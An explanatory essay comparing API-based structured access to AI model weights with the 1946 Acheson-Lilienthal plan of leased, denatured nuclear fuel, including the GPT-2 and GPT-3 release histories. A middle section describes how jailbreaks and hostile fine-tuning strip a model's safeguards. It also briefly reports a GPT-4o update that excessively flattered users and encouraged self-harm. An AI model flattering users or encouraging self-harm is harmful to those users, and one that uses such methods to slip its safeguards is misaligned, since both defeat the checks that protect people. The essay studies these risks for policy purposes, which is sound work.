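# Structured access to AI models as custody, compared with leasing and denaturing in the 1946 atomic energy plan

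## How an AI model can be used without being handed over

Structured access lets people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model, with limits on how they use, change or copy it, while a provider (the company or body that serves the model) keeps the files that make it work. Someone who types a question into ChatGPT has this kind of access, because they receive only an answer. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposed structured access as a middle way between publishing a model and withholding it. Like structured access, an American plan of 1946 for atomic energy aimed to give people the benefit of a dangerous thing while keeping the danger out of their hands. Under that plan, an international body would have owned all dangerous nuclear material and leased out only denatured fuel, which had been altered so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. Whether the two schemes protect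 people in the same way depends on what an AI model physically is and who ends up holding it.

### A file, and the machines to run it

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. The trained model is a file of these numbers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

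The file is small enough to carry. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that a Chinese developer published with its model of that name, lists 2.8 trillion weights. When Moonshot put them online in July 2026, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary external hard drive. (That is about four and a half bits per weight; the developer trained the model to work with numbers rounded this coarsely.)

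Someone who holds the file also needs powerful hardware to use it. To produce an answer, a computer breaks the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through the network to get one more token, then repeats the calculation for the next. The weights normally have to sit in fast memory beside the processors during this process, even though Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of them for any single token. AMD (2026), which makes the chips, says the file needs a lot of memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, describes several set-ups, the easiest of which uses eight of the newest data-centre chips from Nvidia or AMD.

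Few people own such a machine, but plenty of firms rent them out. Hyperstack, which has a commercial interest as one of those firms, ran Kimi K3 on 32 older Nvidia chips at $64 an hour and had it ready for requests eleven minutes after starting the software. A year at that rate would cost about $560,000, well under a hundredth of what a leading model costs to develop. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that the computing power and skill needed to run and retrain the largest models confine the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced actors. Retraining takes more than running, but Hyperstack's figures suggest that fairly modest resources are enough to run such a model. The price would deter a teenager, but probably not a criminal group with money.

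### What passes through an API

Moonshot also runs Kimi K3 on its own computers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the model. A request contains the model's name, the text of the conversation so far, and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the answer and how much effort the model should use. Moonshot's sample program asks for three random numbers and receives them along with some text showing the intermediate reasoning. To ask a follow-up question, the program has to send the whole earlier exchange again.

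The customer sends a few hundred characters and gets a few hundred back, while the 1.56 terabytes of weights stay on the provider's machines. Willison found seven providers serving Kimi K3 through one marketplace, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. Renting Hyperstack's machines for an hour costs $64, which at that price would buy about four million tokens of answers, or roughly three million words. A customer who needs fewer than that per hour has little financial reason to hold the weights. They might still want to hold them to keep sensitive data in-house, to adapt the model to a rare language, or to use it without being watched.

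When a model is offered through an API, every request to it and every answer from it passes through the provider. The provider can therefore monitor how the model is used, set and enforce rules, and withdraw the model if it turns out to do harm.

### Safeguards and how they fail

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Trained refusals are in the model's weights, because the developer trains the model on examples and feedback until it refuses requests such as help with a weapon. Other safeguards are programs and procedures separate from the model that filter requests and answers and monitor accounts.

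A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, usually through a cleverly worded request. Jailbreaks work on models behind an API too. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from volunteers against the leading models of the time, and they describe how developers patch one weakness and attackers find the next. But a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, and the provider may notice it, close the account and fix the model for every user at once.

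Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually far less than the original training used, and it changes the weights themselves. Most fine-tuning is harmless. A company might use it to adapt a model to take medical notes or draft contracts. But refusals are also learned in training and stored in the same weights as everything else, so later training can overwrite them. Tse and colleagues point out that this happens even by accident, when people fine-tune on ordinary data without meaning to weaken anything.

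Someone who holds the weights can deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Researchers have tried to build refusals and gaps in knowledge that survive hostile fine-tuning, with modest results so far. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 training examples can reverse such protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports slightly better results for the best methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge, which withstood several hundred steps of hostile training. A step is one round of adjustments to the weights, and several hundred is very few compared with the original training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome.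 Removing the outer safeguards takes no fine-tuning, because a person who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filters out.

Some providers sell fine-tuning through the API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains an altered copy of the model and serves it to that customer. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a model's refusals this way, and NTIA, a US government agency, made the same point in a 2024 report. Keeping the weights with the provider therefore does not guarantee that the refusals stay intact, but the provider can inspect the training examples and delete the altered copy, which it still holds.

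### Five forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a scale of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Later authors have divided the scale slightly differently. Five forms are enough for a comparison with custody, where the important difference is who has a copy of the weights.

| Form of release | Who holds the weights | What the provider can still do |
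| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use only | The provider | Decide everything, since no outsider sends requests |
| Vetted users | The provider | Choose the users, watch them, cut them off |
| Public API | The provider | Filter requests, close accounts, repair or withdraw the model |
| Weights sent to selected recipients | The provider and each recipient | Enforce a contract, if a breach comes to light |
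| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Publish a better version and hope that people switch |

Each form in the table, down to the public API, lets more people send requests to the model. A provider can also combine forms, as in tiered access, which gives vetted users more capability than the public. The large change is in the fourth row, where a second party gets the file. Tse and colleagues recommend controlled downloads for approved users as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness with less of the risk, and they may well be right for a moderately dangerous model. This form is also the closest to leasing, in which the owner hands something over on conditions and keeps the title. But an owner can get reactor fuel back, whereas someone who returns a file or promises to delete it may have kept another copy, and the provider has no good way to find out.

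A developer can widen access to a model step by step, but it cannot take back the weights once it has published them. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened it to more users and offered an API, and finally published the weights. It could have stopped at any point before that last step. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served from its own computers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could not have recalled those copies if the same fault had appeared in them. A website can remove its copy of a file, which stops casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded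 remain. NTIA describes one model, Mixtral 8x7b, that its French developer Mistral released over a file-sharing network, with no central site to take it down from.

Developers still publish large models. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

### Owning, possessing and controlling

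Ownership, possession and control usually go together, but they can be separated, as with a hired car. The hire company owns the car. The customer possesses it, because it is parked in the customer's drive, and mostly controls it by deciding where it goes. If the company has fitted a device that can stop the engine remotely, it keeps some control without possession. A taxi passenger gets the journey without owning, possessing or controlling the car.

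An API customer uses a model that the developer still holds, like a passenger in a taxi. A person who downloads open weights runs the model themselves, like the driver of a hired car that has no device to stop the engine. Moonshot still has legal rights over Kimi K3 after publishing it. Under the licence, a business that sells access to AI models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Retaining ownership in this way may work well against a company with an address and a legal department, but it is weak against others. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that Meta's open models served Chinese military purposes although Meta's licence forbade military use.

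If a thief takes the car, the company notices and the police may bring it back, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. A provider therefore has custody of the weights only while nobody else has them. This can be hard to tell when a developer rents its computers, because the weights are then on another company's premises and the developer relies on passwords, encryption and a contract to control them.

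### The claim and its two tests

The claim being tested is that structured access is custody, meaning that the provider keeps possession and control of a dangerous thing while others use what it produces, and that custody protects people in a different way from denaturing. Denaturing makes the material itself safer, whoever holds it, while custody works only as long as the custodian keeps the thing. For AI, the claim depends on where the safeguards are. Tse and colleagues list the main tools for managing models of intermediate risk as checks on customers' identity, restrictions on requests and answers, and oversight of how people deploy the model, and they observe that all of these need the developer to control the interface between user and model. The claim would be wrong, or at least too simple, if some protection in the weights lasted whoever held them (most likely from leaving dangerous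 material out of the training data), or if denatured fuel also needed guarding.

We can compare cases by asking what protects the world if the user turns hostile, and what protects it if the provider loses control.

A provider that offers a model through an API can limit misuse by training the model to refuse some requests, filtering and monitoring its use, and closing accounts. All of these safeguards can fail, but the provider can fix them. If the provider loses control of the weights, the filters and monitoring no longer apply. The new holder is then limited only by the trained refusals, which can be removed, the cost of the machines needed to run the model, and whatever the model never learned. A provider can therefore have excellent filters but guard the weights poorly. Denaturing protects a material in the same way whether or not its holder is authorized.

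## The 1946 plan: owned plants, leased fuel and denatured material

The idea that denaturing makes nuclear material safer no matter who holds it comes from a plan that five American consultants wrote in about seven weeks in early 1946. The United Nations had just set up a commission to study the control of atomic energy, and the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, needed a position. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to the five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity supplier. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and three executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer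 and colleagues, 1946), now usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, offered their scheme as "a place to begin" and not as a final plan.

The plan is based on the physics of uranium and plutonium. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. When a neutron hits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can split and release energy and more neutrons, which may split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps this reaction steady, while a bomb lets it grow until the material blows itself apart. Uranium-238 can't sustain a chain reaction by itself, but in a reactor it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, mostly plutonium-239, which works in both reactors and bombs. A country can therefore get material for bombs by enriching uranium, which means raising the share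 of uranium-235, or by running a reactor and extracting the plutonium. Generating only electricity requires much the same mines and plants.

### Ownership instead of inspection

Under many early proposals for control, nations would promise not to build bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Barnard and his fellow consultants began with this idea but gave it up. Inspectors would have to check every stage between the mine and the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch the staff as well as the instruments and the accounts. They doubted that able people would take such dreary work. They also pointed out that inspectors who do no research may not recognise a factory that works on an unfamiliar principle. And as long as nations competed in this field, a government that suspected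 its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat as well.

Inspectors would also have to judge purposes, because a uranium mine that feeds power stations looks like one that feeds a bomb programme. The plan removed this difficulty by making a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, the only lawful operator of such mines. Any other mine would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended to do with the ore. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The same rule covered enrichment plants and reactors for making plutonium. Inspection would continue, but it would be a much smaller job.

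This argument works well for things people can see but less well for a hidden mine, and the consultants accepted that camouflage could make a particular site hard to find. They answered that a programme running all the way from ore to bombs would be too big to hide. They also wrongly counted on rich uranium ore being scarce. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that by the 1950s uranium had proved too abundant for control of the mines to work. That damages one layer of the plan more than the reasoning behind it, since enrichment plants and large reactors are hard to build wherever the ore comes from.

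*The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress (Wu 1972), reports that Acheson and James Conant, a member of his committee, thought of the plan mainly as a warning device. If a government set out to build a bomb, other countries would learn of it early enough to respond. Much of the plan makes more sense on this reading. The consultants rarely claimed that a measure would make a weapon impossible, and they often estimated how long a government would need to get around the measure.

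### Which activities were dangerous

The consultants did not want the Authority to run everything. They thought that a complete monopoly would be hard to live under and would lose public support, so they looked for a line between activities that only the Authority should carry out and activities that anyone could. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they divided the making of a bomb into three problems:

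1. getting the raw materials;
2. producing plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality and in sufficient quantity;
3. turning these materials into weapons.

An activity was dangerous if it solved any one of the three problems, either as it stood or after subtle alterations. The test was strict enough to cover mining, which solves the first problem, even though nobody can make a bomb with a mine alone. The consultants made an exception for amounts of material, or rates of production, that were small compared with what a weapon needs.

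| Activity | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | They contribute nothing to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, of the wrong quality, and too little power to make more |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe with some supervision | Turning the fuel into weapons would be slow and conspicuous |
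| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Solves the first problem |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Solves the second problem |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Solves the second problem |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps to solve the third problem |

(Thorium can't start a chain reaction, but with enough uranium to begin with, a reactor can turn it into another explosive material.)

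The consultants judged installations by both the quality and the quantity of their nuclear material. They considered an installation safe if its material was denatured and there was too little of it for a bomb, provided that the installation made little new material. If the material met only one of those two conditions, the installation might still be safe with some supervision. If it met neither, the installation was dangerous. Power reactors fall into the middle group because they need a lot of fuel and rely on its being denatured. The consultants called them a more marginal case.

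The Acheson-Lilienthal report did not treat its line between safe and dangerous activities as permanent. It proposed that the Authority do its own research on explosives, partly so that the Authority would be the first to learn if a "safe" material had become dangerous. The report also raised the question of how the Authority could withdraw an activity from national hands after such a discovery, but did not answer it.

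### What denaturing does to uranium and plutonium

Secrecy kept the consultants from explaining denaturing in detail. The State Department (1946) explained in an April press release that denaturing works by adding an isotope with the same chemical properties as the explosive material. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan*, modern lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, uranium-238 denatures uranium-235, and plutonium-240 (with some plutonium-242) denatures plutonium-239.

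The choice of an isotope matters because chemists separate substances by differences in how they react. An atom's chemical behaviour depends on its electrons, and all isotopes of an element have the same number of them. A chemist can separate plutonium from uranium because they are different elements, but two isotopes of uranium react almost identically, so dissolving the mixture or treating it with acid leaves them mixed.

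Isotopes can still be separated by their small difference in weight. One of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, combined uranium with fluorine to make a gas and pushed the gas through porous barriers. A molecule of the gas weighs 349 units if it contains uranium-235 and 352 units if it contains uranium-238. At a given temperature the lighter molecules move faster on average, by a factor of √(352/349), or about 1.004. They therefore get through each barrier only slightly more often, so the plant has to repeat the step thousands of times. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 are even harder to separate because they differ by only one unit. Denaturing relies on isotopes being much easier to mix than to separate, which takes a factory.

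The mixture still works as fuel because most power reactors contain water or graphite to slow the neutrons down, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 so readily that a few per cent of it is enough. A bomb's chain reaction has to run on fast neutrons because slowing them takes too long, and with too much uranium-238 in the material, the reaction can't grow fast enough to explode.

Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split without being hit, and the stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early, so that the weapon blows itself apart with less force. Plutonium-240 also gives off more heat, which makes the material awkward to handle. But it doesn't dilute the explosive as uranium-238 does, because fast neutrons can split it too. A better weapon design might cope with the early start, though it wouldn't help much with uranium that is too dilute.

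The consultants did not distinguish between the two cases in public. They wrote that denatured material could not be used for effective explosives by any method then known unless someone first removed the denaturant. They doubted that anyone would find a way around this and were certain that it would take a very large scientific effort, but they added that it did not seem impossible in principle.

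### Power, leased fuel and tracers

The plan offered the benefits of atomic energy in three forms, and in each of them the user received something different.

The first was electricity. The Authority's own reactors for making plutonium would also produce a great deal of heat. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggested that the Authority use it to generate power and hand that power over at the plant's bus bar, the heavy conductor through which a power station's output leaves. The host country would then transmit and sell the electricity as it liked. Alternatively, the Authority could supply steam and let the country generate the electricity. Either way, the country would get energy without holding the dangerous material, much as an API customer gets a model's answers without its weights.

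A hostile customer of such a plant has only electricity, but a hostile government could seize the plant itself, and the consultants did not think the Authority could stop it. They expected any United Nations guard to be "little more than a token." They therefore planned for custody to fail by spreading plants and stocks among nations, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would face others with the same facilities on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allowed, and would store material in denatured or dilute form where it could. Under these conditions, they estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to influence a war.

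Leased fuel was the second form. A country that wanted a reactor would send its design to the Authority. If the Authority approved, it would license construction and lease the country denatured uranium or plutonium. The consultants wanted power reactors to have no place for inserting extra uranium or thorium, since the reactor would turn these into new bomb material. They suggested making the structure of iron or lead that the operators couldn't remove. Such reactors would need more fuel from time to time. The Authority would often send engineers to them, mainly to advise the operators, and the consultants expected these visits to reveal more than a formal inspection would.

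Tracers, the third form, are radioactive substances whose radiation lets people follow their path through a body or a chemical process. The consultants saw no security reason to limit their use. A hospital could receive them without a lease or denaturing, because nobody can build an atomic bomb from them.

The middle case is the one that bears on custody. Here the Authority would keep title to the fuel and lease it only after denaturing it. The lease would let the Authority approve the design, set conditions and send its staff in. It would also give the Authority a legal ground for demanding the fuel back if the line between safe and dangerous moved, and leverage, because the user would need fresh supplies. But a lease could not physically prevent a government from keeping the fuel and shutting the Authority's staff out.

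Denaturing would then delay the making of weapons from the stolen fuel. The government would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste from the fuel, separate the fuel from the denaturant, and build plants for making weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the consultants' estimate that, with the fuel from one reactor of practical size, it might take about two or three years to get from diversion to a small number of weapons.

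Neither leasing nor denaturing would have been worth much alone. The lease made it likely that other countries would notice the start of a diversion, and denaturing gave them time to respond. If the leased fuel had been ready for weapons, a breach might have been discovered too late to matter, because a government could fit such material into a prepared device within days or even hours, as Nuclear Policy 101 points out. If the Authority had sold denatured fuel outright, its staff would have had no right of entry, and much of the two or three years gained by denaturing might have passed before anyone noticed the diversion.

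The consultants expected only about half of all atomic power to come from safe reactors. The fuel for these reactors had to be made in dangerous plants, which would remain an international monopoly and would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from a safe reactor. This ratio is about what one would expect, because a fuel-making reactor produces very roughly one new plutonium atom for each atom it splits, and the new atom later yields a similar amount of energy. The safe reactors would also have to wait some years while the Authority built up a stock of denatured fuel.

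This dependence involved safety as well as supply. The consultants wrote that the safety of a whole atomic energy programme would always depend on the motives of the people running it. But once an international body had taken over the dangerous operations, others could run further operations whose safety did not depend on their motives. Denaturing thus extended the plan to more users, but it could not replace the Authority's custody of the mines and plants, because somebody had to make the fuel and hold it before it was denatured.

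### The scientists' statement of 9 April 1946

The State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946, and the public placed more hope in denaturing than the consultants had perhaps intended. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, called together twelve of the project's leading scientists and managers, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, two of the consultants. The State Department released the group's statement on 9 April.

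The scientists denied that the plan had ever relied on denaturing alone, and said that no system that did so could provide adequate safety. They estimated that a country with denatured material would need plants like those at Oak Ridge, though smaller, to make bombs from it. Building the plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, or some months if the plants already existed. Unless other countries had good reason to believe that no such plants existed, the scientists thought it unwise to count on even a year.

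| Starting point | Result | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government seizes the Authority's plants | Enough weapons to influence a war | A year or more (consultants) |
| A government diverts the denatured fuel of one power reactor | A small number of weapons | Two or three years (consultants) |
| A government has denatured material but must build separation plants | A significant number of weapons | One to three years (scientists) |
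| A government has denatured material and the plants to separate it | A significant number of weapons | Some months, and possibly well under a year (scientists) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since a small number of weapons may be too few to influence a war. Still, they suggest that denaturing would have delayed a government's weapons by a year or two at most, and by much less if it had a separation plant ready.

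The scientists also made a concession that was probably more important. They said that in some cases denaturing would not completely prevent someone from making a weapon but would make it much less effective. This goes further than the estimates of time, because it concerns a bomb made from material that still contains the denaturant. The consultants had described such material as unusable by any known method. The scientists could not say publicly which cases they meant, but later information points to plutonium. According to Nuclear Policy 101, several of the plan's scientific advisers already knew that improved designs might overcome the problem of bad timing, and American tests proved such designs in the late 1940s.

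The statement also implies that denatured material is safer in anyone's hands, but that how much safer depends on what else the holder has. Someone with no separation plant would need years to turn it into a weapon, while a government with a secret plant would need months. Under the plan, the Authority's monopoly on separation plants was meant to keep every user years away from a weapon. Denatured fuel therefore still needed some guarding, although guards would have more time to respond than they would with material ready for a bomb.

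### Baruch, the United Nations and the trustee

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations commission, which he did on 14 June in the speech that became *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Baruch kept the Authority, the division into dangerous and non-dangerous activities, and the supply of denatured material under lease "or other arrangement". But he trusted denaturing less than the consultants had. He told the commission that it seemed "overestimated by the public as a safety measure", and that even denatured material needed suitable safeguards. Wu records that he had spoken more bluntly of false hopes before the talks opened. Baruch also thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

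Baruch also weakened the ownership requirements. He asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, whereas the consultants had wanted the Authority to operate every mine. Wu traces this to Baruch's advisers and to mining executives, who argued that international ownership would upset wages and infringe on private enterprise. Baruch was stricter about enforcement. Violators would face punishments fixed in advance, and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working.

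The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order, putting disarmament before international control. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported it to Washington as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

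The commission nevertheless kept working, and its majority developed the idea of ownership. Its first report, at the end of 1946, dropped the requirement that the international agency own mines and unmined ore. Its second, in September 1947, returned to agency ownership of source materials, nuclear fuel and dangerous plants, but with a new account of what the agency could do as owner. Wu quotes the central phrase, which describes ownership "in the sense of a trust exercised on behalf of signatory States jointly."

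In law, a trustee holds the legal title to property but must use it for other people's benefit, on terms set by someone else. The commission wanted the treaty to limit closely how the agency could dispose of its materials. The treaty would also set the principles for distributing plants and stocks among countries, because a choice that affected world security seemed too important to leave to the agency. A body that holds all the world's dangerous material could misuse it or favour one side, and a trust addresses this risk by legally binding the custodian. Denaturing lacks this weakness because denatured fuel resists misuse by the custodian as well as by the customer. It is hard to say how well the trust would have worked, since an agency controlled by one bloc might have ignored its terms, and a government that expected this had little reason to join.

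The Soviet Union seems to have held a similar view. Gromyko called the concept of international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in countries' internal affairs. He would accept periodic inspections but not inspectors stationed permanently in a country. By May 1948 the commission was reporting a stalemate.

A gentler proposal than Baruch's would probably have failed too. His changes may have made agreement harder, since Summerscales writes that the Soviet government had shown cautious interest in the original plan, and Oppenheimer later described Baruch's version as a negotiating position and not a basis for agreement. But Gromyko objected to international ownership itself, which was even more prominent in the consultants' version than in Baruch's. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a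 collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the failure had more than enough causes, including mistrust that had been growing since early 1945, conflicting interests around the world, and an American administration that had lost any hope it had by mid-1946.

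The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the commission's talks ended for good that November. In 1945 Vannevar Bush and Conant, both members of Acheson's committee, had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build one, while Groves had suggested twenty. The Authority was never set up, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on the more limited role of oversight.

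### What became of denaturing

The plan failed over ownership, inspection and the veto, so the negotiations never tested denaturing. Wu observes that denaturing did not even become a major issue, partly because so many delegates already doubted it. In 1972, she judged that the principle had gone 25 years without being demonstrated in practice. Her judgment underrates denaturing for uranium and, as later became clear, overrates it for plutonium.

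Denaturing works fairly well for uranium. Most power reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, which is in effect uranium-235 denatured with uranium-238. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further. By the reasoning of 1946, an enrichment plant would take at least a year to build and almost another year to yield its first gram of weapons-grade uranium. Denaturing still has the limits that the scientists gave in April 1946. A country that already has an enrichment plant can use it on the fuel, and will produce weapons-grade uranium sooner than if it had started with natural uranium.

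Plutonium denaturing failed. In 1962 the United States set off an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada using reactor-grade plutonium, which contains more plutonium-240 than weapon-grade plutonium. The government kept the test secret until July 1977, so Wu could not have taken it into account. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* reports that the test succeeded, yielded less than 20 kilotons and confirmed that such plutonium can make a nuclear explosive. The department has not released the exact yield or the quantity of plutonium because, it says, this would help countries trying to build a bomb.

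Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium*, observes that the test that seemed to settle the question has produced some of the greatest controversy about it. Britain supplied the plutonium, and the dispute is over how much plutonium-240 it contained. If the share was low, the test is weaker evidence about the plutonium that today's power reactors produce, in which the unwanted isotopes can make up as much as 40 per cent. That doubt about this one test is reasonable, but it is not a good reason to return to the consultants' view, because weapon design has improved a great deal since 1946 and the official position is that reactor-grade plutonium works. Plutonium-240 is best seen as a nuisance to weapon designers, especially inexperienced ones.

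Denaturing succeeded with uranium but worked less well with plutonium, which the plan most needed to denature. The consultants thought that uranium was scarce, and they expected a large power industry to depend on plutonium from the Authority's reactors.

It also affects reactors that run on uranium. The uranium-238 that denatures their fuel absorbs neutrons while the reactor is running, and some of it becomes plutonium. This plutonium can be used in a weapon, although it was first thought to contain too much plutonium-240 and plutonium-242. Fresh fuel can therefore be turned into bomb material only in an isotope separation plant, but spent fuel, though intensely radioactive, contains plutonium that a chemical plant can extract.

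## GPT-3 and the theory of structured access

The consultants of 1946 could plan to distribute reactor fuel because they had a denaturant to mix into it, which was meant to make the fuel hard to use in bombs. In February 2019 OpenAI, the American company that later built ChatGPT, thought its language model GPT-2 was too risky to publish, and it had no comparable way to make the model safer. It withheld GPT-2 at first and then released it in stages. With its next model, GPT-3, it kept the weights and sold access to the model.

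### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, about one two-thousandth as many as Kimi K3. It could write several paragraphs of coherent text, although getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company, including misleading news, impersonation and automated spam. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the training data.

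OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 without its help. It hoped to keep their number small at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do. According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought withholding the full model was a smart precaution, and others thought it was a publicity stunt. EFF, a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while the public could not, and that headlines about a robot apocalypse followed.

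In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. It would publish larger versions some months apart and look for misuse after each one.

| Month in 2019 | Largest version published | What OpenAI still held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million weights | The three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | The two largest, which it shared with selected partners |
| August | 774 million | The largest, which partners were studying |
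| November | 1.5 billion | No version of the model |

(OpenAI's first announcements gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.)

Sharing with partners is the part of this release that most resembles leasing, because outsiders received a model on conditions. In August OpenAI also published a legal agreement that other organisations could use to share models non-commercially. But such an agreement binds only those who sign it, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions conversations with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2.

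By November the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* adds that people in a Cornell University survey gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, so the last step seemed to add little risk. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Staged release let the company gather evidence before it published the full model, but afterwards the company could not stop a real propagandist from fine-tuning the model in the same way.

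### GPT-3 and the API

GPT-3 was much more capable, and in June 2020 OpenAI began to offer it through an API without publishing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. Selling access would help to pay for research. The models were so large that few organisations could have run them anyway. And an API would let the company respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful. Only the last reason is mainly about safety, and a company with no safety worries might have made the same choice for the other two. A company that profits from keeping custody of a model will probably do so for longer, but it also has a reason to give more people access.

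The service started as a private beta with approved customers. Before a customer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed it, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it, and how the customer would deal with misuse. The company was most wary of applications that would let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject. It preferred those that kept a person in the loop, filtered the output or stuck to one topic. It said it would cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support), or for doing too little to restrain their applications' users.

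Two years of controlling access to GPT-3 showed OpenAI that it had misjudged how people would misuse the model. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported stopping hundreds of actors who had tried to misuse GPT-3, though this is its own count and nobody knows how many it missed. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand, but a pilot study then showed that such caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI revised its policies in response to what it learned, and it ended the waiting list once it felt more confident of catching misuse. If it had published the weights, it would have seen little of this misuse and could have stopped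 almost none of it.

OpenAI (2024) told NTIA about a later case, in which it worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using two of its newer models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company. This seems right, although a government's hackers could presumably find another model after losing their accounts.

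### Information and tool

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treated GPT-3 as an early example of a more general method. At the time, people who worried about dangerous AI research mostly debated which results to publish. Shevlane thought this debate overlooked that a model is a tool as well as information. It is information because it exists as a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On a suitable computer, it is also a tool that can finish an essay or sort social media posts by political category. A developer can let people use the tool in certain ways without giving them the file.

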